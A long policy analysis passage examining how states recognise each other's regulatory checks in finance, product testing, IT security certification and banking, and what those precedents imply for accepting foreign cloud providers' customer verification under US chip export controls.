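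The most important omission is evaders who need no false identity. A Chinese-owned company can register in Singapore under its real name, with real directors, and pass a properly conducted check in any state whose rules stop at the direct customer. A genuine customer can let someone else use its account, or a thief can steal its login. Three identity checks would be no better than one at finding these evaders. Tracing ownership would expose the Chinese-owned company, and monitoring how customers use the chips might expose the shared or stolen accounts. The provider renting out the chips must do this monitoring anyway, so recognition does not weaken it. If most evaders are like this, states lose little by dropping the repeated identity checks, and some of the $4 million would be better spent on finding parent companies.

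### What recognition has required elsewhere

The optimistic case comes from two officials of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Tafara and Peterson (2007), in *A Blueprint for Cross-Border Access to U.S. Investors*, proposed that foreign stock exchanges and brokers could serve Americans without registering with the SEC. They set several conditions:

- The foreign rules must be comparable in substance to American ones.
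- The foreign regulator must have similar powers and a similar approach to enforcement.
- The two regulators must share extensive information about supervision and enforcement.
- The SEC must keep its power to pursue fraud.

According to Verdier, Tafara and Peterson also wanted joint inspections, a new assessment at least every five years, and a warning to investors that they would not have the usual American protections. They expected investors to pay less and be better protected, because regulators would cooperate to close gaps in the oversight of cross-border business.

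The SEC's 2008 arrangement with Australia followed this plan closely, but by early 2011 the SEC had not granted a single exemption under it. The financial crisis and personnel changes at the SEC had drawn attention elsewhere. Verdier also suspects that few companies wanted the arrangement enough to campaign for it, since large American brokers could already do business in many foreign markets. An agreement between Australia and New Zealand on documents for selling securities got much more use. It took effect in June 2008, and by October 2009 Australian companies had used it 211 times and New Zealand companies six times.

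Verdier concludes that recognition among many states needs strong common institutions, which only Europe has. Elsewhere, he expects it to work between pairs of states with developed markets, similar regulatory aims and a comparable ability to supervise companies. Companies must want access to the other market, and the two regulators must cooperate more closely than they normally do. He doubts that one state can use recognition to raise another's standards, because the stricter state would open its market to poorly regulated companies and couldn't easily tell whether the promised improvements were real.

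Many jurisdictions have used recognition in finance, as Pan notes in *A Response to Pierre-Hugues Verdier by Eric Pan* (2011). Verdier agreed in *A Response to Stavros Gadinis and Eric Pan* (2011) that similar arrangements had existed for decades, but thought the newer ones went significantly further. The SEC has since allowed substituted compliance for some French firms. Recognition in finance is therefore less unusual than the Australian episode suggests, but France and Australia are the kind of partners that Verdier's conditions favor.

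Nicolaidis and Shaffer set similar conditions but give more weight to domestic politics. Besides compatible regulation, they look for domestic agencies that can deliver what negotiators promise, and for shared arrangements to monitor compliance and settle disputes. They call successful recognition "managed" because states can adjust it in four ways: what they require beforehand, how automatically they accept a foreign decision, how much the agreement covers, and what safeguards apply afterward. States can offset weakness in one by being stricter in another, so two states with rather different rules might begin with a narrow agreement and widen it as they learn about each other.

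### How compute compares

The United States and Japan would probably meet Verdier's test of general regulatory capacity. But no Japanese agency is responsible for testing whether cloud providers identify their customers, so Japan has no counterpart to the SEC in this field. India has such an agency, CERT-In, but its regulatory aims differ from those of the United States.

Davies, in *Trust and Mutual Recognition in the Services Directive*, observes that recognition is usually thought to require trust beforehand, whereas common legislation creates trust as it operates. The November 2026 rule may partly replace common legislation, because it makes Japanese data centers check for Chinese ownership much as American exporters do. After a few years of license applications, US officials should have some idea of how well the data centers do this. However, if several accepting states each asked Japanese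 providers to apply a different ownership test, much of the duplication would return. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe this problem in product testing, where laboratories that certify goods for export must learn a different standard for each market.

American agencies may be as great an obstacle as foreign ones. US trade officials pushed for the 1997 agreement with the EU, but the Food and Drug Administration and the workplace safety agency later obstructed parts that they thought would compromise their missions. Several agencies also share responsibility for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the November rule, but the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review export license applications, and a promise from the bureau might not bind them.

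Commercial demand is also uneven. Japanese providers have a good reason to want recognition if it would let them put advanced chips in Singapore without a license, as American companies can. But foreign companies have little influence in American politics, and the American companies benefit from the present rule. The customers who would save on repeated checks are scattered, and saving $200 gives them little reason to campaign for recognition.

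The biggest difference between compute and finance is who bears the risk. Tafara and Peterson could accept foreign protections weaker than American ones, as long as US investors seemed comfortable with the additional risk. An investor can read a warning and decide not to buy, but the victim of an attack from rented servers gets no warning or choice, and neither does a government whose chip controls have failed. An accepting state would therefore have reason to demand stronger checks for compute than for finance.

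Withdrawing recognition should be easier here than in many fields. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call withdrawal the "nuclear option" and note that it may not always work. Britain, for example, could hardly stop its citizens from watching foreign satellite television. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips at once, but it can't take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied. Recognition would therefore be safest for customers who could do little damage before someone discovered a mistake in the checks.

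States could start cautiously by using the four adjustments that Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe. The United States could require Japan to supervise the checks and to make providers record each customer's ultimate parent. It could accept the identity findings but have its own providers screen every name against US lists. It could limit the agreement to small orders from companies registered in Japan or the United States, and reserve the right to inspect files afterward. The customer that wants 1,000 H200s would then need a new check, because its order is large and much of the evidence about the customer comes from a register in Singapore.

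## How do states accept each other's product tests and certificates?

States have long accepted foreign tests of telephones, machinery and medicines without adopting each other's product rules. Usually, a body in the exporting state tests the product against the importing state's rules. This method would suit compute because the exporting state needs no matching rule of its own. Japan has no general rule requiring cloud providers to identify customers, but a Japanese body could still examine whether a provider's checks meet American requirements.

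**Conformity assessment** is checking whether a product, process or organization meets stated requirements. It includes testing a sample in a laboratory, inspecting a factory and issuing a certificate. **Accreditation** is an accreditation body's assessment of whether a laboratory or certifier is competent to do this work. For example, if a toaster needs a certificate, the laboratory that tests it may need accreditation.

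### Testing to the importer's rules

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States used the traditional method. It had separate annexes for six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices.

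Suppose a German company wanted to sell a cordless telephone in America. The German economics ministry would first designate a German laboratory as competent to test against American technical rules. The Community would then propose the laboratory to the United States, which had 60 days to agree or object. The United States could contest the laboratory's competence only with documented evidence. Once on the agreed list, the laboratory would test the telephone against those rules and certify it, and the American regulator had to accept the result without further testing.

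The agreement stated that neither side had to accept the other's standards. The United States accepted that a German laboratory could apply American telephone rules properly, without conceding that European rules were good enough.

A state can go further and accept the other state's rules as equivalent to its own. The laboratory would then test the telephone against European rules alone, and the United States would treat it as meeting American ones. This saves the manufacturer a second set of tests, but the importing state has to trust the foreign rules as well as the laboratory, and has to reassess whether the rules are equivalent whenever either state changes its law. Changes matter less under the traditional method. In 1998, each side promised the other at least 60 days' notice of most new rules, and the laboratories would test to the new rules once they took effect.

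The authority that designated a laboratory also had to audit it regularly. Foreign officials could join an audit only if both sides consented. If one side doubted a listed laboratory, two joint committees had ten days each to resolve the matter, after which the doubting side could have the laboratory suspended. The laboratory could be permanently removed from the list only if the other side agreed. Regulators could still take an unsafe product off the market immediately.

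Under the telecommunications annex, a laboratory that subcontracted work remained fully responsible for the result and had to keep a register of its subcontractors. A similar clause could cover compute providers that buy ownership research from other companies. The agreement also did not oblige either side to accept results from a third country just because the other side did. Under a similar rule, if Japan recognized Singapore's checks, the United States would not have to do the same.

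### What became of the six annexes

The telecommunications annex of the 1998 agreement began with a 24-month transition in which each side evaluated test reports from the other's laboratories. The annex could become fully operational only after a "representative number" of laboratories had been accepted under the electrical safety annex. The negotiators presumably wanted to stop either side from taking the benefits in one sector while delaying another. But this condition also allowed a reluctant agency to delay a sector that it didn't regulate.

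The annexes on telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and boats appear to have come into use, while those on electrical safety and medical devices appear to have stalled. On the American side, the two stalled annexes depended on the workplace safety agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Nicolaidis and Shaffer found obstructing parts of the agreement.

The medicines annex also failed at first, but regulators later revived it. It covered inspections of drug factories and required each side to find the other's whole inspection system equivalent, not just its laboratories competent. The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* defined equivalent systems as similar enough for an inspection report to provide "adequate information" for deciding whether a factory had met each side's legal requirements. The procedures did not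 have to be identical.

That definition would work well for customer verification. A Japanese provider could use different registers and forms from those an American provider uses, as long as its file contained the information an American official needs to apply American law. For the Singapore-registered company, the file would have to show where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The two sides never fully implemented the 1998 annex, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). They made progress once they began to watch each other's inspectors at work. The EU already had a program in which officials from two countries audited the drug inspectorate of a third. In 2014, the FDA began to observe these audits, starting with a British and Norwegian audit of Sweden's inspectorate. By March 2017 it had observed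 13 more, according to the regulatory affairs association RAPS (2017).

The EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections of factories making human medicines were equivalent to its own. That November, the FDA accepted inspections by seven of the present member states: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain and Sweden. It added the others singly or in small groups, ending with Slovakia in July 2019, two weeks after Germany. All these countries applied EU medicines law, yet the FDA assessed each national inspectorate separately and took more than 20 months to get from the first group to the last. A state considering whether to accept foreign customer checks would have at least as much reason to examine the foreign supervisors as well as the law.

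The benefits grew as the assessments progressed. The EU let importers stop retesting human medicines made and tested in the United States only after the FDA had recognized every member state. Each batch still needs a signed certificate from the manufacturer. The two sides extended the arrangement to veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA completed the veterinary assessments on May 29, 2026. The arrangement excludes human vaccines for now. Both sides reserve the right to inspect factories in the other's territory at any time.

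Since October 2025, EU authorities may also rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States, but they decide case by case according to the risk. The regulators already trusted each other's domestic inspections, yet they added foreign ones only after a pilot program, eight years into the revived arrangement. The United States would face a similar question in deciding how far to trust a Japanese cloud provider's findings about a company in Singapore.

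### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

The EU and Switzerland had chosen the more ambitious method, an agreement that recognized medical device certificates on the basis of equivalent regulations. This let Swiss manufacturers sell in the EU without a second certification. In 2021 the EU replaced its device rules, and the agreement needed an update to cover the new ones.

According to the European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), the EU would not fully update the agreement until Switzerland accepted a broader treaty on how it would follow EU law and settle disputes. The two sides had been negotiating that treaty since 2014. As a stopgap, the EU proposed keeping existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree on this in time.

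Recognition ended on May 26, 2021, the day the new EU device rules became fully applicable. The EU stopped accepting existing certificates from Swiss certifiers. New medium- and high-risk Swiss devices needed certification by a body inside the EU, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative there. The Swiss rules do not seem to have been the obstacle. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, reported in *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021) that Switzerland was aligning its device law with the new EU rules and that its revised ordinance came into force the same day. The Commission was in effect using the device chapter as leverage in a larger negotiation, although it described the dispute as one about fair competition. The EU had done much the same when it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges expire in 2019.

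Switzerland depended more on the medical device trade between the two than the EU did. *EU-Switzerland*, a trade-press article, reported that Switzerland sent 46 percent of its medical device exports to the EU and bought 54 percent of its device imports there. The EU sent 5 percent of its device exports to Switzerland and bought 10 percent of its device imports there. Switzerland kept accepting existing certificates from EU certifiers even though the EU had stopped accepting Swiss ones.

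The two sides signed a package in March 2026 that would update the agreement, but the current position lasts until both ratify it, according to the industry association MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). Swiss device makers have been without recognition for more than five years. The European Parliament approved the package on November 25 by 584 votes to 13. The lower house of the Swiss parliament has yet to approve it, and Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026) adds that all 27 EU member states must also agree and that a Swiss referendum is widely regarded as inevitable.

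An agreement on cloud checks would face the same risk if it named particular rules as equivalent. The United States issued two rules on chips and remote access in 2026 alone. If each new rule required an update to the agreement, the stronger partner could use every update to demand something unrelated. Certifiers who test against the accepting state's current rules could start using the new text without an update to the agreement.

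### Why security agencies limited what they accept

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national scheme, often run by a government cybersecurity agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), members accept certificates from each other's schemes.

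Before members recognise a new scheme's certificates, their experts follow its work on real products to see whether it applies the standard as they do, and they return periodically afterwards. A country without a scheme can join as a "certificate consuming" member, which accepts certificates but issues none. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus did so in August 2025. A state with no supervisor for cloud verification could similarly accept foreign checks without asking others to accept its own.

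Despite this peer assessment, in 2014 the members narrowed what they recognize. The standard grades evaluations by how deeply the laboratory looked, from evaluation assurance level (EAL) 1 to EAL7. Under the previous arrangement, from 2000, members recognized evaluations up to EAL4. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, they now generally recognize evaluations only up to EAL2, unless the product was evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, which is a set of security requirements for one type of product that government agencies, manufacturers and laboratories write together.

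The reason was that certificates were hard to compare. Without a shared profile, a manufacturer could largely define the security claims that the laboratory would test, so two certified firewalls might have passed quite different tests. Deeper evaluations also depend more on the evaluator's judgment. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*, the members agreed at a 2012 meeting in Paris that shared profiles would help to produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Two nations objected to the EAL2 limit for products without a shared profile, presumably because it would devalue their schemes' more thorough certificates.

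Customer verification has the same problem. Looking up a company's registration number takes little judgment, but finding an owner who is hiding behind several shell companies takes skill and persistence, and an accepting state can't easily tell from the file how skilled or persistent the investigator was. Experience with the Common Criteria suggests that states would readily accept registration checks but hesitate over findings about hidden owners, which the November 2026 rule depends on. A shared profile for tracing owners might reduce that hesitation.

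### Who checks the certifiers

An importing state can't inspect every foreign laboratory, so it often relies on accreditation. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other. Teams from several countries check whether a national body follows ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation, and only bodies that pass can take part in mutual recognition.

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran separate arrangements of this kind. A single organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced both on January 1, 2026. Global ACI promises in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) that existing accreditations will remain valid through the change. UKAS, the British accreditation body, reports in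 *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* that the new organization has members and other participants from 142 countries.

In September 2025, 41 European accreditation bodies demanded changes to the statutes of the new organization, Global ACI, and threatened to consider withdrawing, according to DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* (2025). DAkkS, the German body, wanted every contradiction with European law removed. It attended Global ACI's April 2026 meetings only as an observer, and the members planned to vote on amended statutes that June.

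Accreditation leads to recognition only if a state refers to the arrangement in its law, or if the operators of a voluntary scheme refer to it in their contracts (DAkkS, 2026). Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) contains a model clause that regulators can use to make this reference. World trade rules also encourage governments to negotiate mutual recognition for products.

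### Certifying a provider's checks

Cloud customer verification could use most of this system. Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security published a detailed standard for verifying customers. A Japanese certifier, accredited for the task, would visit the data center in Osaka and check its procedure against the American standard. It would then sample customer files and retrace some of the owners. If the procedure passed, the certifier would approve it for a limited period, and a US provider could rely on the Japanese provider's file about the Singapore-registered company.

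The bureau would need to recognize the certificate as due diligence, and a Japanese authority would need the power to designate certifiers and suspend bad ones. These changes are modest compared with making the two countries' verification laws match. Japan would not need a customer-identification law, and the United States would not have to relax its own requirements.

Cloud customer verification has no precise standard to certify against. A laboratory can measure a telephone's radio signal against a numerical limit, but two honest certifiers could disagree about whether a provider's due diligence was "robust", the word in the November rule. American officials may also be less willing to trust foreign certifiers with export controls than with telephones. The January 2026 rule, for example, requires laboratories testing chips bound for China to have their headquarters in the United States.

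The medicines arrangement is a closer model for customer verification than the telephone one, because a drug inspector examines a continuing process and the manufacturer then signs a certificate for each batch. A certifier could likewise approve a provider's verification procedure, and the provider could sign a dated statement about each customer who passed through it.

### Why customers are harder to test than products

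A manufacturer might cheat on a product test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. But Volkswagen had sold millions of similar cars, so anyone who suspected the fraud could drive one on the road and measure its exhaust. Fraud in customer verification is harder to check this way because each evader of chip controls can set up a different shell company. An evader can also study a published verification standard and prepare the documents it calls for.

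Bad product tests also tend to be discovered. If a telephone causes interference, people complain, and the regulator can buy another from a shop and test it. Bad customer checks are harder to discover, because a Chinese-owned company that has passed as Singaporean has every reason to pay on time and avoid attention. A careless certifier could therefore keep its accreditation for years.

Finally, product certification assumes that a tested design stays the same while the factory makes copies of it. This is less true of IT products, since a Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version and the next software update may change the product. It is much less true of customers, whose ownership can change at any time. A certificate for the Osaka data center would stay useful only if the certified procedure required the provider to check for changes of ownership, and if the provider kept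 doing so between the certifier's visits.

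## How do financial regulators decide that foreign rules are equivalent?

Financial regulators often judge whether another country's rules are good enough. In the EU the result is an equivalence decision, and US agencies call the practice substituted compliance. The EU also makes this kind of judgment for data protection. A certifier who tests a Japanese provider against American rules does not have to judge Japan's own rules.

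### How the EU reaches a decision

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can declare foreign rules equivalent only where an EU law gives it that power. The Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) reports about 40 such provisions in 17 laws. The Commission had used them to make more than 280 decisions about over 30 countries. Each decision covers a narrow subject, such as credit ratings or stock exchanges, so a country's rules can be equivalent for one subject and not for another.

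A foreign government can ask for an assessment, but it has no right to one, and no right to a favorable decision even if it meets every criterion. If the European Commission does an assessment, it questions the foreign authorities about how their system works, sometimes with help from the EU agencies for banking, securities and insurance. It examines supervision as well as the text of the rules. The foreign system must fully achieve the results that EU law is meant to achieve, but it need not be identical to the EU's. The Commission demands stronger assurances from countries whose companies do a lot of business with the EU, because a mistake about them would do more damage. It generally publishes its draft decision for 30 days of public comment.

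The Commission can limit an equivalence decision to certain companies or products, or to the companies that one foreign regulator supervises. It can also add conditions or a time limit, for example when it wants more experience of working with the foreign supervisor.

Afterwards, the three EU agencies watch for changes in foreign law and supervision and report confidentially each year to the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The insurance agency has visited Bermuda to see how the authorities there were applying the rules the EU had accepted.

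A country can lose equivalence if the jurisdiction that granted it tightens its own rules. The EU tightened its law on credit rating agencies in 2013, and in 2019 the Commission repealed its equivalence decisions for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. These countries no longer met the standard and had decided that too little business was at stake to justify amending their laws. Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States kept their status. A small country with few data centers might also decide against amending its laws if the United States kept revising its rules on cloud customers.

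### Clearing houses in London

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade and pays if one of them defaults. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) lets British clearing houses go on serving EU banks and trading venues. EU law set three conditions:

- British clearing houses must be subject to binding requirements equivalent to the EU's.
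- British authorities must supervise them effectively and enforce the requirements.
- Britain must have an equivalent system for recognizing foreign clearing houses.

Britain easily met the first two conditions, because it had copied the relevant EU law into its own when it left the EU and the Bank of England was still the supervisor. The Commission had more doubts about the third, because a temporary British scheme gave the Bank wide discretion to withdraw recognition from foreign clearing houses, which created legal uncertainty for them. The Commission accepted that the condition was met for now, and in the same decision reserved the right to amend, suspend or revoke its own recognition at any time.

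Although the two sets of rules were nearly the same, the decision expires on June 30, 2028, because the EU depends on London more than it would like. A single British clearing house handles more than 90 percent of centrally cleared interest-rate derivatives in euros (contracts whose value depends on interest rates). The Commission feared that suddenly ending recognition would disrupt the market, but it didn't want the dependence to become permanent. It had made temporary decisions in 2020 and 2022 and replaced each one before it expired. A new EU law also requires certain banks and other firms to keep active accounts at clearing houses inside the EU and put some of their trades through them. The EU's securities agency, ESMA, had to assess the law's effect by June 25, 2026, and the Commission must report within six months after that.

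The equivalence decision covers British rules and supervision, and ESMA separately decides whether to recognize each clearing house. According to FX News Group's *ESMA extends tiering and recognition of three UK-based CCPs*, ESMA has extended recognition of ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear until the 2028 expiry date. It treats the first two as important to the stability of the EU's financial system, which allows it to impose stricter requirements on them. Recognition also depends on the Bank of England giving ESMA immediate and continuing access to information. A similar two-stage system for compute would let the United States accept Japan's rules in general but still refuse a particular Japanese provider.

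The EU has also used conditions to get around a legal difference that neither side wanted to change. EU law required clearing houses to collect enough collateral on exchange-traded futures to cover the two days it might take to sell off a defaulting member's positions, whereas US law required enough for one day. Mondaq's *Update on third country equivalence under EMIR* calls this difference the crucial obstacle to an EU decision on American clearing houses. In 2016, according to Shearman & Sterling's *EU and US Authorities Adopt Determinations*, the Commission found US law equivalent for clearing houses whose own rulebooks used two days for their members' own trades and met two further requirements. It exempted American agricultural contracts traded and cleared within the United States. Clearing houses that wanted European business could adopt the stricter rule themselves, without any change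 to US law.

### An American decision about one French company

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates dealers in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on, say, interest rates or currencies. It requires dealers to hold enough capital to absorb losses and to report regularly on their finances. In September 2024, Goldman Sachs's Paris subsidiary asked to follow EU rules instead. The CFTC agreed 20 months later in its *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection With Certain Capital and Financial* (2026).

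The company had to apply even though the CFTC had approved EU capital rules for some French and German dealers in July 2024. Those dealers followed the EU's rules for banks and large investment firms, whereas Goldman's subsidiary came under newer rules for smaller investment firms. For the new order, the CFTC examined only how France had applied the EU rules and how the French supervisor enforced them, so a dealer in another EU country would have to apply separately.

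The CFTC says that it compares the results of rules rather than their text line by line. This matters in its treatment of market risk, the risk that prices move against the dealer, because the American and European rules use different formulas to reach the same capital requirement. Suppose both rules put a dealer's market risk at $10 million. The American rule multiplies that figure by 12.5 and requires capital worth 8 percent of the result, which is $10 million × 12.5 × 0.08 = $10 million. The European rule adds the $10 million directly to the dealer's required capital.

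Elsewhere the results did differ, and the CFTC had to decide which differences it could live with.

| Subject | US rule | EU rule, as applied in France | What the CFTC decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest permitted capital** | $20 million | €750,000 | The dealer must keep $20 million |
| **Capital against market losses and defaults by trading partners** | 8 percent of assets, weighted by risk | Sum of separate charges for each kind of risk | Comparable |
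| **Financial statements** | Monthly | Quarterly | Not comparable; the dealer must file monthly |
| **Early warning** | Notice if capital nears the minimum or the surplus falls by 30 percent | No sufficiently comparable notice | The dealer must report a 30 percent fall within two business days |
| **Large withdrawals by owners** | Notice two business days ahead | No advance notice | No extra notice, since the monthly statements will show them |
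| **Data from the dealer's risk models** | Monthly | Details go to the French supervisor | Left to the French supervisor |

The order has 25 conditions, though several only define which dealers can use it. The conditions spare the company some duplicate work. For example, its monthly filings can use the forms it already prepares for the French supervisor, translated into English and with amounts converted into dollars. But the company still has to send the CFTC information regularly, so the CFTC continues its own supervision while also relying on the French supervisor's.

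The CFTC also considered whether the French supervisor could enforce the rules, which Verdier thought foreign governments could rarely judge well. It found that the supervisor had the necessary powers to inspect and punish. The CFTC had no information-sharing agreement with the French supervisor covering such dealers, so it required the dealer to report to it within 24 hours if the French authorities order the dealer to hold more capital or restrict its business.

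Two of the CFTC's general rules would be important for compute. First, if a dealer breaks the foreign rules, the CFTC can punish it for breaking the corresponding American ones. A cloud provider allowed to follow foreign rules instead of American ones would therefore still face American penalties for a careless check. Second, a dealer can use substituted compliance only if the foreign law binds it. A Japanese cloud provider that voluntarily verified its customers, however thoroughly, would not qualify.

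### The Swiss stock exchanges

The procedure looks less technical when the foreign country is in a dispute with the EU. Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade certain shares on EU markets or on foreign markets that the Commission considers equivalent. The rule at first covered shares that traded on EU markets, including those of big Swiss companies, so EU firms could not have bought those shares in Zurich without equivalence.

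The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) found that Swiss law met four legal conditions, which concerned supervision, fair admission of shares to trading, information for investors and the prevention of market abuse. The Commission nevertheless limited the decision to one year. According to a later Commission statement republished by Mondo Visione, it would consider "progress made towards the signature" of a treaty on the wider relationship between Switzerland and the EU when deciding whether to extend the decision. Swiss makers of medical devices later lost their recognition because the same treaty was not in place. The Swiss government immediately attacked the 2017 decision.

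Germany's financial regulator asked for a renewal in July 2018. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) repeated most of the earlier findings about Swiss law but extended recognition for only six months. There was still no treaty by June 30, 2019, and the European Commission let recognition expire.

Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure. From January 2019, a foreign exchange needed Swiss permission to trade Swiss shares, and the Swiss regulator would refuse it if the exchange's home country restricted its firms from trading those shares in Switzerland. On July 1, 2019, the Federal Department of Finance applied this rule to the EU, banning its exchanges from trading Swiss shares. As SIX (2018), the company that runs the main Swiss exchange, explained, the ban let EU firms keep buying Swiss shares in Zurich, because the EU's trading requirement did not apply to shares that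 had no market in the EU.

The Swiss countermeasure meant that Swiss companies could no longer list their shares in both Switzerland and the EU, which the law firm Loyens & Loeff says also complicated cross-border mergers. The Swiss parliament made the countermeasure permanent law from 2024. The dispute then eased because the EU narrowed its own rule in March 2024 to shares with an identification number from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The rule no longer covered Swiss shares, so Switzerland lifted its ban on European exchanges from May 1, 2025, according to *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), a chronology by the Swiss finance secretariat (SIF).

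The EU still does not recognize the Swiss exchanges as equivalent. EU firms therefore can't trade European shares on them, as Bloomberg's *Swiss End EU Stock Market Restrictions as Relations Improve* points out. Switzerland is still asking for equivalence.

### Leverage or discretion?

Many in Switzerland saw the episode as political pressure. The Swiss Bankers Association's *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* (2019) argued that the country had long met every requirement for unlimited recognition. The Commission's findings support this, since it had twice examined Swiss law and found no fault that would explain the short time limits. The treaty was not among the four conditions, and the Commission had recognized American exchanges without asking the United States to sign a similar one.

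The Commission could reply that the law left the choice to it. Under the EU directive, the Commission "may" consider a foreign system equivalent if it meets "at least" the four conditions, so meeting them does not guarantee a favorable decision. The National Law Review's *European Commission Adopts Implementing Decision* also reports the Commission's reasons for treating Switzerland differently. EU and Swiss investors traded far more of each other's shares than was usual with other recognized countries, and the two economies were much more closely linked. This argument has some merit, because a treaty on how Switzerland would keep up with EU law could have made it more likely that Swiss rules would stay equivalent.

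These readings are compatible. The Commission probably had the legal discretion it claimed, and it used that discretion to press for a treaty. The pressure worked badly, since the two sides did not sign a package of agreements until March 2026, nearly seven years after recognition expired. But the Swiss could protect themselves only because they controlled where their companies' shares traded. Swiss makers of medical devices had no such defense, and neither would most countries whose cloud checks lost American recognition.

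### The Berne agreement

After leaving the EU, Britain recognized the Swiss exchanges in February 2021, and SIF reports that Switzerland let British venues trade Swiss shares again the same day. The two countries then negotiated a broader treaty, the Berne Financial Services Agreement, and signed it in December 2023. It appears to have been in force since January 2026.

The treaty covers banking, investment services, insurance, asset management and market infrastructure such as clearing houses. In each area, the two states say where they consider each other's rules and supervision to achieve equivalent results. Where the treaty provides for deference, a company can operate in the host country under its home country's rules and supervisor. This lets a Swiss wealth manager serve rich British clients, and a British insurer sell some types of cover to large Swiss companies. In other areas, the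 treaty mainly confirms access that companies already had.

It also requires each side to tell the other about relevant changes to its rules and to consult before withdrawing recognition, duties that the Commission did not owe Switzerland. Either side can still withdraw recognition, but it can't simply let it lapse during an unrelated dispute.

The drawback is that a treaty is slow. This one came into force about five and a half years after the two finance ministers announced their plan in June 2020. Britain's unilateral decision on Swiss exchanges took effect about a month after the end of its transition out of the EU. A treaty on cloud verification would need to leave technical details to annexes that officials could update quickly.

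### What compute could borrow

Comparing results would suit customer verification, but someone would first have to define the result. Capital rules set an amount of money, so regulators can check whether two different formulas agree. A customer check produces a file, so the nearest equivalent would be a set of questions that every file must answer correctly, such as where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The accepting state could then ignore differences in forms and registers, though it would still need evidence that the answers were usually right.

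Partial findings are probably the most useful part of the financial model. The United States could begin with basic registration details and leave out ownership until it saw how well Japanese providers trace it. It could also limit the decision to providers that a particular Japanese regulator supervises. The CFTC limited its order to France even though EU law applies in 27 countries.

Conditions could then fill specific gaps. A Japanese provider might have to record each customer's ultimate parent, keep the evidence for five years and tell the Bureau of Industry and Security within 24 hours if a Japanese regulator found fault with the provider's checks. Japan would not have to write these duties into its own law. But each condition would reduce the savings, and a provider that had to meet 25 of them might prefer to verify the customer again.

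An expiry date would force the United States to review a judgment that may be out of date. Three years, the period in the latest decision on British clearing houses, seems reasonable for rules that change this quickly. The Swiss case suggests that the United States and Japan should agree at the start that renewal will depend only on the quality of the checks and the supervision. Otherwise, Japanese providers could lose recognition because of an unrelated dispute, such as one over car tariffs.

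None of this removes the CFTC's requirement that foreign law bind the company. Unless Japanese law generally requires cloud providers to identify their customers, the United States has no rule to recognize as equivalent, so certification against American rules is more realistic for now. If Japan passed such a law and the United States accepted only the basic identity findings, the US provider would not have to look up the Singapore-registered company's name and address, but it would still have to trace the parent company, which is most of the work.

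## How do banks rely on customer checks made abroad, and would that work for compute providers?

Banks can rely on customer checks made by banks in other countries. This is the closest precedent for recognizing another state's cloud checks, because banks also need to know who a customer is and who owns it. EU member states went further for some years by keeping a common list of countries whose anti-money-laundering rules they considered equivalent to their own, but they later abandoned the list.

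Compute providers could adopt most of the conditions that banks follow. Supervision would be the hardest to meet, since few countries have an authority that checks how cloud companies identify their customers.

### The conditions in Recommendation 17

The international standard is *Recommendation 17* of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), also published by its Caribbean partner body, CFATF. Each country can decide whether to let banks rely on a third party for three steps: verifying the customer's identity, identifying the beneficial owners, and understanding the purpose of the business relationship.

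Suppose the Singapore-registered company already has an account at a bank in Tokyo and now wants one in Madrid. The Madrid bank must immediately obtain information about the company, including its name, its owners and what it wants the account for. An assurance from the Tokyo bank that the company passed its checks is not enough, because without these details the Madrid bank couldn't look for the owners on a sanctions list or notice that a payment didn't fit the company's business.

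The Madrid bank can leave the supporting documents in Tokyo, but it must take adequate steps to satisfy itself that it could get copies on request without delay. Much of the saving comes from requesting copies only when needed, since the bank will never need them for most customers. The bank must also check beforehand whether secrecy or data protection law would stop the Tokyo bank from sending them.

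The Madrid bank must also satisfy itself that an authority regulates, supervises or monitors the Tokyo bank's customer checks and record-keeping, and that the Tokyo bank has measures in place to comply. Only financial institutions and certain other businesses and professions, such as lawyers and accountants, can serve as third parties, so a company that just sells identity checks does not qualify.

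The condition on country risk applies to governments, which should consider what is known about the risk in each country when they decide where third parties may be based. Much of this information comes from the FATF's evaluations of its members.

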